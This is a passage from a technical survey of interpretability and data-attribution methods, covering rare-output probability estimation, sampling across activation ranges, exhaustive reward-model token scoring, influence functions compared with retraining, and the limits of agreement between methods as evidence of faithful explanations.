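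Scanning single tokens supplements corpus examples but doesn't replace them. On 100 latents, descriptions that started from the token scan reached a final score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's examples. The whole gap came from prompts that should have activated the latent but didn't, possibly because some latents need more context than a short template provides.

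The amount of text that probing processes depends on the number of latents. The first scan processes about 512,000 tokens and serves every latent, but each follow-up scan served only the latent that needed it. Only five of the 100 latents needed follow-up scans, which processed 8.3 million more tokens. That averages about 83,000 tokens per latent across all 100, so probing processes less text than the 4.7-million-token corpus pass for up to about 50 latents. For all 100, it processed 86% more. Recording results for every latent during each follow-up scan would remove most of this disadvantage.

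### Outputs too rare to sample

Some inputs are so rare that no practical corpus would contain them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied how to estimate the probability of an output in such cases. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) worked with transformers of one, two and four layers, which are small enough to get reference values by brute force.

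They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, with each token drawn independently. The task was to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. To get reference values, they ran each model on 2³² random inputs of each type, about 4.3 billion. For each combination of model and input type, they then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and gave each method a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. At that budget, plain sampling has about one chance in 15,000 of producing an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ even once.

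Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the output and then correct for having searched. If p(x) is the probability of an input under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the search, then

estimated probability = average of p(x)/q(x) over all samples, counting 0 where the target token is not on top

For example, if the search makes an input a million times more likely, that input counts as a millionth of a hit. The first method uses gradients to raise the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs and uses gradients to propose which token to replace next, as in the token-swap algorithm described earlier.

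A third method doesn't need an input that produces the target token. It records the model's final activations on 65,536 random inputs and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 2³² artificial activations, and counts how many would make the target token the model's top prediction. This assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

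Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that is zero for a correct estimate:

loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

Here p is the reference probability and e is the estimate. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalizes underestimating a risk more than overestimating it. The table gives the average loss over the eight input types.

| Model | Best constant guess | Recombined activations | Gradient search, separate positions | Gradient-guided random walk |
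|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both searches beat the method that only recombines activations. In the largest model, the random walk did clearly better than the search that treats each position separately. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less linear and depend more on interactions between tokens. However, none of the losses is small. Estimates that were all about 11 times too high, or all nearly 4 times too low, would give a loss of 1.48.

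The published losses also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens' reference values. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those values in a real application. In their tests on the same models, the searches often returned zero for the rarest outputs because they had found no input that produced them, so a failed search doesn't show whether an output is rare or impossible.

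Parulekar and Liu also point out that the reference values are noisy. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 2³² samples, so the standard error of its reference value is about 48%. That is much smaller than the methods' own errors, but even 4.3 billion runs don't give an exact probability for the rarest outputs.

Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target, generates new ones near them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold each time. Nine stages that each keep a tenth of the activations would reach a probability of 10⁻⁹. This avoids most zero estimates. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, the method was more accurate than recombining activations, though the two nearly tied on the two-layer model by one measure. When underestimates were penalized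 far more, recombining did better because it tends to overestimate. Both methods can count activations that no actual text would produce.

According to ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, more advanced search methods might have done better than the two in the study. ARC is more interested in methods that don't need to find an input that produces the output in question, since finding one may be practically impossible. In the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

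The experiments don't yet apply to realistic text, where tokens depend on each other, or to harmful behaviour that takes more than one token. For corpus search, they mainly show that finding no examples can prove very little. If a random sample of a million passages contains no instance of the behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as about three in a million, and that bound holds only for text from the same source.

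### Below the top of the list

A list of the strongest inputs also leaves out most of the inputs that activate a unit. These weaker inputs can be of quite different kinds, as with the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B.

In one analysis, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the texts of each collection into five equal groups, from a neuron's lowest activations to its highest, and counted how often common words appeared in each group. In the Quora questions, the word "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. A list of the ten texts with the highest activations could not have revealed this decline, because it shows only the words that are present.

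In any one collection, between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections. So a search that looks at the whole range still needs to include several kinds of text.

*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) tested how well short descriptions fit neurons in two image-recognition models across all activation levels. For each of 200 neurons, crowd workers marked whether the described concept was present in each of 90 images, with two workers per image. A description scored well if the presence of its concept correlated with the neuron's activation. The study compared five ways of producing descriptions, at a total cost of $720.

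The best of the five methods was the only one designed to fit the entire range of activations. The paper suggests this is why it did best, and says methods based only on the most strongly activating inputs give descriptions too specific to fit lower activations. That seems plausible, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The ranking did at least stay the same when SigLIP, an image-and-text model, did the labelling.

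Sampling the whole range takes some care, because most inputs barely activate a typical latent or neuron. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 or more on 1,000 of a million items. A random sample of 300 would probably contain none of them. It works better to divide the corpus into bands of activation, draw the same number of items from each, and scale the results up to the size of each band:

estimated items with the concept = band size × share of the band's sample with the concept

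| Activation | Items in the corpus | Items sampled | Share with the concept | Estimated items with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1,000 | 100 | 95% | 950 |
| Above 0 but below 5 | 49,000 | 100 | 30% | 14,700 |
| 0 | 950,000 | 100 | 1% | 9,500 |

In this made-up case, 95% of the items that strongly activate the unit contain the concept, but only 31% of all the items that activate it do. The unit also fails to respond to 38% of the items that contain the concept. The 38% figure is shaky because the estimate for the bottom band depends on a single item in the sample, so it would be sensible to label more items from that band.

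The corpus pass already computes every activation, so counting the items in each band and keeping a random sample from each adds almost no computation. The extra work is in labelling the items. For units that can take negative values, such as the BERT neurons above, the lowest bands are as important to check as the highest, because a strongly negative activation can affect later layers as much as a strongly positive one.

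### What activates a unit and what it changes

A perfect account of a unit's inputs wouldn't show how the unit affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described units by their effects instead. Liu and colleagues looked at how often a description based on a latent's effects differs in meaning from one based on its inputs.

Their agent raises a latent's activation, usually at the token where the latent is most active, and records which next tokens become more or less likely. It then writes a description of the effect and revises it for up to ten rounds. Out of 250 latents, 215 ended up with descriptions of both the input and the output that passed the agent's tests. Liu and colleagues sorted these pairs into three groups, with help from a language model:

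| Relation | Share of latents | Activating text | Tokens that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No clear relation | 7.0% | "Progress" and related words | "whilst", "enquiry" |

So 70.7% of the latents had an effect that their input description didn't directly state. The exact figure depends on judgement, since someone could reasonably call tourism and holiday destinations the same concept. When two researchers independently classified 40 latents, they chose the same relation for only 70% of them. But the latent that responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel" shows that a search for activating text can miss something important. Someone who increased that latent's activation to make a model write about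 solitude would probably get an unexpected result.

One remedy is to rank items by the unit's effect on the output instead of its activation. This effect can be measured exactly by running the model again on each item without the unit and recording how much the output changes. But such a search loses the main advantage of an ordinary corpus pass, which is that one pass covers every unit. Each unit now needs its own additional pass, so the 425,984 latents mentioned earlier would need 425,984 additional passes through the corpus.

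Attribution patching makes the computation manageable again. Removing a unit sets its activation to zero, so the estimated effect is minus the activation times the gradient.

Suppose two latents are active on the same sentence, one with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, and the other with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 0.8. Ranking by activation puts the first latent ahead, but the estimated effect of removing the second on the output is eight times as large. Similarly, when a researcher compares a good answer with a bad one to find the latents responsible, the latent whose activation differs most between them may have little effect on either.

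This brings back the errors of first-order estimates, which a staged search can reduce but not remove. The result also applies only to the chosen output. A latent may have no effect on the next token but a large effect on one fifty words later.

### When every input can be checked

Most of these problems disappear when there are few enough inputs to test them all. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten open-source reward models by having each one score every possible one-token answer to questions that involve values.

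Searching a complete vocabulary avoids the need to choose a corpus and includes every rare token. The scores cover the whole range, from best to worst. Since a reward model's score is its output, the inputs that activate the unit are the same ones that change the output.

Reward models trained for similar purposes scored the same tokens quite differently. Their scores also changed with the wording of the question, and some showed biases about particular groups of people. Common tokens tended to score higher than rare ones. An optimiser that looks only for the best answer couldn't have found this last pattern, because seeing it requires scores for the whole vocabulary.

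A one-token answer can't contain an argument, a qualification or a contradiction. Reward models learn mostly from full answers, so a single token is an unusual input for them, and many tokens are only fragments of words. The ranking of single tokens may therefore be weak evidence of how a model scores the full answers it was trained to judge.

One of Liu and colleagues' latents shows how much the surrounding text can matter. The first scan covered the full vocabulary of 255,994 tokens, and none activated the latent, which would have suggested that it never responds to anything. When the agent placed "Despite" before each token, 39 activated it, led by "soundness" at 9.75 and "flawless" at 9.06. Testing a random 50,000 tokens after "Despite" found only four, with a maximum of 7.75, so a partial scan missed the strongest inputs even with the right context.

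There are too many longer answers to test them all, so Christian and colleagues used a gradient-guided search. The complete list of one-token scores can help check this method because it identifies the best one-token answer. If a gradient search restricted to one token misses that answer, the gradient ranked the token too low to be tested. Finding it would be weaker evidence that the search works for longer answers, because a one-token search can't encounter the problem described earlier, in which two tokens have to change together.

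A harder test would use a small vocabulary and score every two-token answer. A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens gives a million such answers. At the speed assumed earlier, a reward model with 2 billion parameters could score them all in about two minutes, provided it processed the question only once. The researcher could then run the gradient search many times on the same vocabulary and count how often it finds the best pair. If it rarely did, that would be a good reason to distrust the search on longer answers, where nobody can check its results.

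## Comparing retraining with influence functions on training data

Why a model came to respond as it does depends on its training data, so running the trained model on every possible input still wouldn't explain it. Leave-one-out retraining measures what one training example contributed, and an influence function estimates the result from gradients. Retraining is the exact measurement here, but it is noisier than a corpus search or activation patching, so when it disagrees with the influence function, it isn't obvious which one is wrong.

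### From retraining to a formula

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the estimate as follows. Let L(z, θ) be the loss on training example z for a model with weights θ, and suppose that training has found the weights that minimise the average loss over n examples. Now give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

average loss + ε·L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing z. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for every ε

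∇(average loss) + ε·∇L(z) = 0

As ε changes, the weights must move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H·(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here H is the Hessian of the average loss. Multiplying by −1/n gives the change in the weights when z is absent, and multiplying that by the gradient of some quantity f gives the change in f:

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

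Usually f is the loss on a query, a text for which someone wants to explain the model's prediction. A positive value then means the model would do worse on the query without z.

The gradient of the loss on z gives the direction and strength of z's pull on the weights. The Hessian describes how steeply the average loss curves upwards in each direction. Removing a pull of a given strength moves the weights a long way in a nearly flat direction but only a little in a steeply curved one, because a larger move there would raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian accounts for this curvature and converts the pull into a distance.

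The mean of a list of numbers is about the simplest trained model. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, which is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − x)². The slope of this loss is θ − x, so for the number 10 it is −6. The second derivative is 1 for every number, so the Hessian is 1. With f = θ, the estimated effect of removing the 10 is

(1/5) × 1 × 1 × (−6) = −1.2

The mean of the remaining four numbers is 2.5, so the exact effect is −1.5. The estimate of −1.2 is too small in magnitude because it uses the curvature of all five losses, and removing one number also removes a fifth of the curvature. Dividing −1.2 by 0.8, the fraction of the curvature that remains, gives −1.5. For a mean of n numbers, the estimate is too small by 1/n of the exact effect, so with 1,000 numbers the error would be 0.1%.

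### Which question the estimate answers

Influence functions originated in robust statistics in 1974. Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017 and reported close agreement with retraining on small models. Basu and colleagues later found the estimates fragile in deep networks.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate this assumption. Their loss often has directions that are flat or curve downwards, and training rarely runs to convergence. The usual fix is damping, which adds a positive number λ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it can be inverted. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that with such fixes, the estimate no longer approximates leave-one-out retraining.

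In the five-number example, setting λ = 1 makes the damped Hessian 2 and shrinks the estimate from −1.2 to −0.6, far from the true −1.5. But damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving the weights away from their present values. Dropping the 10's term from the average loss, adding a penalty of ½(θ − 4)², and minimising the total exactly moves θ from 4 to 3.33, a change of −0.67. The damped estimate is therefore fairly accurate for retraining that keeps the model close to its original weights.

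### A reference from 2,550 training runs

Li and colleagues' 2,550 training runs allow a direct comparison of retraining with influence estimates. They chose 50 of their 1,024 sequences at random before computing any influence scores, so the test isn't limited to examples that the estimates ranked highly. For each of 50 random seeds, they trained once on all the sequences and once without each of the 50, using the same starting weights and data order. Removing a sequence shrank its batch from eight to seven and left the other batches unchanged. Without this pairing, the difference between two runs would also include the effect of a different shuffle.

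They used 487 passages as queries. For each query, they ranked the 50 removed sequences by the measured change in loss, averaged over the 50 seeds, and compared this ranking with the ranking by influence score. The rank correlation, averaged over queries, was 0.397 (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) for LoRIF, their own method, and 0.365 (0.353 to 0.377) for LoGRA.

These intervals reflect only the choice of queries. All 487 queries share the same 50 removed sequences, so a different draw of 50 might shift both figures by more than the intervals suggest.

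The retraining reference covers only a sample of 50 sequences, because removing each of the 1,024 in turn, with 50 seeds, would take 50 × 1,025 = 51,250 runs. For any one query, the most influential sequence has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the test measures how well the estimates rank typical sequences but not whether they find the most influential one.

### How seed noise limits agreement

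A correlation of 0.4 looks poor, but noise in the reference would lower the correlation even if the estimates were perfect. Suppose that the true effects of different examples have a standard deviation of s, and that the measured effect of one example varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5s. If the researcher averages over m seeds, the highest correlation that any estimate can be expected to reach is

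s ÷ √(s² + (5s)²/m) = 1 ÷ √(1 + 25/m)

In this made-up example, the correlation between measured and noise-free retraining effects is 0.20 with one seed and 0.82 with 50. If influence-function estimates had a correlation of 0.40 with the 50-seed measurements, their correlation with the noise-free effects would be about 0.49.

Anyone with several seeds can estimate this limit by splitting them into two halves, averaging the effects within each half, and correlating the two sets of averages. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of all the seeds together is 2r/(1 + r), and the limit is the square root of that. For r = 0.5, the reliability is 0.67 and the limit is again 0.82. Without this check, a low correlation could mean either a bad estimate or a noisy reference.

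Averaging over seeds gives an example's average effect on models trained in a certain way, but most people who use influence functions want to explain one particular model. Li and colleagues also averaged the influence scores over their 50 fully trained models. Someone with a single model can't do that and would probably see lower agreement.

### Redundant examples

More seeds don't help with redundancy. Suppose that a weight w sets how strongly a model predicts a fact, from 0 for not at all to 1 for full strength, and that k documents state the fact. Training minimises

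k × ½(w − 1)² + 0.1 × ½w²

where the second term is a small penalty on large weights. The solution is w = k/(k + 0.1). With a single document, w is 0.909, and removing the document takes it to 0. With ten documents, w is 0.990, and removing one leaves 0.989, a loss of only 0.0011. The ten single losses add up to 0.011, but removing all ten documents together loses 0.990, about 90 times as much.

The influence function gives an estimated loss of 0.0010 from removing one of the ten documents, close to the exact 0.0011. Someone who read either method's list would conclude that none of the ten matters much.

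### Removing random halves

The linear datamodeling score is a test against retraining that removes many examples together. It takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data. Li and colleagues used subsets of half the data.
2. Retrain on each subset and record the model's output on a query.
3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs, and average it over queries.

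Testing random halves of the examples instead of single removals mostly fixes the problem of seed noise. If effects add up and a typical single effect has size s, the total effect of a random half of 1,024 examples varies between subsets by about s × √1,024 ÷ 2 = 16s. With seed noise of 5s, one run per subset would allow a correlation of up to 0.95, compared with 0.20 for single removals.

It helps much less with redundancy. A random half of the training data omits all ten copies of a fact only once in 1,024 draws. On average it keeps five, and in the example above, w is still 0.98 with five copies. The score also tests sums over hundreds of examples, so a method could do well on it while misjudging many individual examples.

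Li and colleagues computed the score for several methods on a small language model and its full training set. EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used, approximates the Hessian layer by layer and recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries. LoRIF, LoGRA and TrackStar store compressed gradients and apply a Hessian approximation to them. The gradient dot product also uses compressed gradients but leaves out the Hessian. The last method in the table ranks training texts by the similarity between the model's internal representations of each text and of the query.

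| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Time for 487 queries |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.312 | 211 seconds |
| TrackStar | 0.262 | 241 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 210 seconds |
| Similar representations | 0.010 | 0.15 seconds |

LoGRA and the gradient dot product compress the gradients to the same size, so most of the gap between 0.312 and 0.058 must come from the Hessian. As the last row shows, similarity between representations barely predicted the results of retraining, so it is a poor measure of influence.

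*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to online reinforcement learning, where a model's behaviour generates its later training data, so removing one example also changes the examples that follow. Its first-order estimate scored 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated control tasks, while an older gradient method scored 0.06 and 0.14. A version that accounted for the changes in later data did no better than one that ignored them.

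A researcher can test for redundancy by removing the highest-ranked examples as a group. Li and colleagues did this for ten queries on the full training set, with three seeds. Removing the 128 sequences with the highest LoRIF scores raised the model's perplexity on the query by 0.87, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. Removing the 128 with the lowest scores reduced it by 0.07. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of the data raised perplexity by 7.9, and removing the lowest-scoring 10% reduced it by 2.7. Removing data also shortens training, but it does so equally whether the sequences have high or low scores, so the difference in perplexity shows that the ranking separates helpful sequences from unhelpful ones.

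### Wrong values that still separate strong from weak

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how estimates with large errors can still pick out useful groups. TRAK is a gradient method that approximates the model as linear in its weights, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies an approximate leave-one-out formula that corrects for lost curvature, as dividing by 0.8 did for the five numbers.

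Tong and colleagues prove that the correction for lost curvature adds almost no error. But the linear approximation can produce errors as large as the influence itself. A training example closely related to the query still scores much higher than an unrelated one, because their true influences differ by more than these errors.

One test used a simulated classifier with 200 weights. When the query was a copy of the training example, 95% of the true influences were above 0.111 in absolute value, and when the two were unrelated, 95% were below 0.067. The linear approximation put these limits at 0.180 and 0.121, which is 60% to 80% too high, but the first limit was still about 1.5 times the second.

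Random projection can destroy this separation. The ratio of the two limits was 1.11 with half of the dimensions left, 0.89 with a quarter and 0.42 with a tenth. A ratio below 1 means that some unrelated examples scored higher than some copies. LoGRA also did better with less compression. Its linear datamodeling score was 0.137 in a heavily compressed version, 0.214 with four times as many dimensions and 0.312 when that number was quadrupled again.

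The proofs cover only models with fewer weights than training examples, which excludes most language models. Tong and colleagues report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the sentences with the highest influence scores have the property that a prediction depends on. They removed every sentence that their filters identified as having the property from a corpus, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. They kept only test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The correct predictions on those items presumably depended on the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

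The properties were four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The models were GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked 5 million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, which removes whatever the two sentences have in common.

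Researchers compared three ways of approximating the Hessian when computing influence functions. For sentences of the form "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten training examples ranked most influential had the right pattern. The best figure was 51% for two of the other patterns and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, it was 35% in a general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia.

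Most of the other top-ranked sentences for the grammatical patterns contained partial evidence for those patterns, so they aren't all mistakes. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself".

For facts, only 19% of the top ten Wikipedia results from one of the three methods mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and 66% mentioned just one. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

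The reference for facts also looks noisy. On 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, filtering lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net loss of about 100 facts. But 261 facts went from right to wrong, so about 160 must have gone from wrong to right. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers. For example, with "Warsaw" filtered out, the model can answer "Prague" for the Czech Republic. Chance could also explain some changes, because they trained each model with one seed and the two models saw their data in different orders. If some of the 261 losses were due to chance rather than the filtered sentences, even a perfect method would score below 100%.

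### Facts that exist nowhere else

When a fact is invented, researchers know which documents taught it to the model. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on two kinds of invented facts: functions that always return the same value, and rules for sending objects to different queues. They varied the number of documents that state each fact from 1 to 50. For the functions, they also added distractors, which are documents phrased like the test question but about an irrelevant function. When N documents state a fact, a method's score is the share of those documents that it ranks in its top N, averaged over three seeds.

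With one document per function, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC found 70%. With 50 documents, TRAK fell below 10% and EK-FAC fell to 45%. With distractors, TRAK found almost none. No other gradient method got above 35% on the functions, and none got above 32% on the rules.

Yu and colleagues treat the decline as a failure of the methods, but part of it may be correct behaviour. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one should change very little, as in the example with ten documents. An accurate estimate of leave-one-out retraining should therefore give each document a low score, but the measure counts documents that state the fact, regardless of the effect of removing them.

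The loss function contributes to these low scores. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the usual loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), and show that

gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

For a token that the model predicts with 99% confidence, the factor is 0.01. So once the model has learned a fact well, the tokens that state it contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the rest of the document outweighs them.

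They fix this by using the log-odds gradient and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per function plus distractors, the plain gradient dot product found 1% of the right documents. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised this to 30%, the log-odds gradient alone raised it to 35%, and the two together found all of them. Across all settings, the two changes raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

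Yu and colleagues also ran a retraining test on an existing benchmark of real facts, to check whether the new loss had only made the methods better at finding documents that state a fact. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained with eight seeds, and measured the drop in the model's accuracy. With the new loss, the largest drop rose from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, it rose from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. So the new loss also helps to find documents that together affect the model's accuracy. This may be because it no longer lowers a document's score when the model has learned its content well, which is likely when other documents contain the same information.

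### Text matching against gradients

BM25 is a text-search formula that uses no model and, like the TF-IDF filter described earlier, rewards shared rare words. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it did well at every level of redundancy, with and without distractors. An invented function's name appears in both the question and the documents about that function, and that one shared word is enough for BM25 to match them. A gradient score instead adds up contributions from every token in a document, and most of those tokens are unrelated to the fact.

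BM25 does worse when no distinctive word marks the right documents. In Sindlinger and colleagues' test, it scored 100% for reflexive pronouns, presumably because the correct and incorrect sentences differ in such a word. It matched the best influence method on one other pattern and did worse on the remaining two. It also did worse on facts, because the incorrect sentence's score was subtracted from the correct sentence's. If the correct sentence is "Paris is in France" and the incorrect one is "Paris is in Germany", the word "Paris" cancels out, so any sentence about France scores about as high as one about Paris and France. BM25 improved substantially when they ranked by the correct sentence alone.

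A document that states a fact need not have influenced the prediction. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, stress that attribution aims to find causal influence, not word overlap. Yet BM25, which ranks passages by word overlap, did very well on their main test. They used a model trained on Wikipedia abstracts to generate sentences. For each sentence, they retrieved training passages, trained the model on them for one more step, and measured how much the sentence's probability changed. With one passage per sentence, the average change was 159% for BM25, 3.9% for TrackStar and 1.6% for a random passage.

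This test measures how training on a passage now would change the model. A passage that repeats the words of a sentence will make that sentence more probable, even if the model had already learned the same thing from a hundred other passages. Retraining without the passage measures how the model would differ if it had never seen it, and the model may be no different if it could learn the same thing from the other passages.

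The advantage of BM25 also depended on the kind of text. Berdoz and colleagues' method briefly trains one copy of the model towards a generated sentence and another away from it, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies. With 20 passages per sentence, their method and BM25 were close on Wikipedia, at 77% and 68%. On novels and other literary texts, where the model's output owes more to style than to particular facts, the figures were 471% and 104%. They retrained from scratch for only four sentences, all from the literary model, but this was the only part of the study that measured the effect of removing passages. Removing the passages that their method found raised the loss more than removing those that BM25 or TrackStar found.

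Text can also influence a prediction without stating the fact. Many sentences that mention Paris could make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital, even if none of them mentions France. A search for documents that state the fact would rank these sentences low, which is right for someone who needs a source to cite. For someone who wants to know which data to delete, a better test is to retrain the model once without the top documents from BM25 and once without the same number of top documents from an influence function, then compare how much the prediction changes.

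## Whether agreement between methods shows that an explanation is faithful

Exact tests such as retraining take so much compute that researchers often compare two fast methods instead and treat agreement as evidence that the explanation is faithful. They reason the same way when an optimised input resembles the top corpus examples. Such agreement is weaker evidence the more often the two methods would also agree on a false explanation.

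### The argument from agreement

The reasoning has three steps:

1. Two methods support the same explanation.
2. They would be unlikely to do so if the explanation were false.
3. So the explanation is probably true.

Anyone can check the first step by comparing results. The second is an assumption, and Bayes' rule shows how much depends on it:

P(true | agree) = P(agree | true) × P(true) ÷ P(agree)

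The same observed agreement can raise the probability that an explanation is true by a lot or a little, depending on how often the methods also agree on false explanations. Suppose an explanation is equally likely to be true or false beforehand, and the methods agree on 90% of true explanations. If they also agree on 20% of false ones, agreement raises the probability of truth from 0.5 to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. If they agree on 80% of false ones, it rises only to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40) = 0.53. In both calculations, the denominator is P(agree), the total probability of agreement across true and false explanations.

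Adding more methods doesn't fix this if they share an error. Suppose that a share c of false explanations come from an error common to every method, so that all of them support the explanation, and that each method independently supports a share r of the other false explanations. The chance that n methods all support a false explanation is then

c + (1 − c)rⁿ

With c and r both at 0.2, the probability that all the methods support a false explanation is 0.23 for two methods and never falls below 0.2, however many methods are used. Even if every method always supports true explanations, unanimous agreement can raise the probability that an explanation is true from 0.5 to at most 1 ÷ 1.2 = 0.83.

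### Errors that methods share

Two methods that use the same corpus will both miss patterns that are absent from it. For the BERT neuron that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, an exact search and a gradient-based ranking of the Quora questions could both point to songs, but neither could find the different pattern that appears in novels.

Methods can also agree because they share a score. If both rank sentences by peak activation, their agreement doesn't show whether the explanation fits the weaker activations that make up most of a unit's activity. Every method may also agree on which texts activate a direction that a sparse autoencoder has learned but the model doesn't use. A description of that direction would explain nothing about the model.

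Two methods sometimes agree because the same person or model writes the descriptions for both. A language model that reads two lists of top texts may find the same familiar theme in both. Giving the lists to different people, without telling them which method produced each one, would remove that source of agreement.

Methods can also agree because their algorithms are similar. For this reason, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) left some pairs of methods out of their averages in *Order in the Court*. One such pair was integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, a method derived from it. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.97 for one of the models on short film reviews. Similar names are a poor guide to such overlap, though, since Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP had an average correlation of only 0.28.

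### What independence requires

Philosophers of science discuss this problem under the name of robustness. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that a result deserves more trust when several independent methods detect it, but he warned of pseudo-robustness, where the methods only seem independent. One of his examples was a family of mathematical models in biology that all implied natural selection between groups is weak. Michael Wade had shown that the models shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection.

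Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober raised a more basic objection in 1993. Anything that several models all imply must be true if we know that at least one of them is true, but if they may all be false, their agreement may reflect only what they have in common. This objection applies to gradient methods, which all replace the network with a simpler approximation.

Jonah Schupbach's account from 2018 is easier to apply. On his view, a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation of the results so far, because it would probably have given a different result if the rival were correct. The methods needn't be independent in every respect. For the BERT neuron, the rival explanation is that the song pattern comes from the choice of corpus. Running the original method on a collection of novels can rule that out, but running a second gradient method on the same questions can't, so changing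 the corpus is more useful here than changing the algorithm.

Epidemiologists give similar advice. *Multi-Method Causal Evidence Synthesis* (2026) describes triangulation, a tradition of applying methods with different assumptions to the same question. According to the paper, the standard accounts don't specify how to combine the results into a single measure of evidence. Interpretability researchers have the same problem, because nobody knows whether the rate at which methods agree on false explanations is closer to 20% or 80%.

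### Computing a quantity and explaining behaviour

Agreement does support the narrower claim that a shortcut computes the same quantity as the exact method. In GPT-2, attribution patching matched exact patching almost perfectly on thousands of latents. Coincidence can't credibly explain that, so the shortcut works for the latents and prompts tested.

Agreement between methods does not show that the quantity they measure explains the model's behaviour. For the food and music neuron described earlier, removing any one food word from "Soup, bread, cheese and rice" lowers the value by 2, and the gradient gives the same figure. But neither method reveals that the neuron also responds to music.

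*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that the field has no general logic for moving from experimental results to claims about mechanisms. It distinguishes several steps that researchers can easily confuse. Information may be present in a component without the model using it. Researchers may know that a component affects the output without knowing what role it plays, and knowing its role doesn't show them how the components work together. A close match between two estimates of a patching effect is evidence only about whether the component affects the output.

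### The dispute over attention

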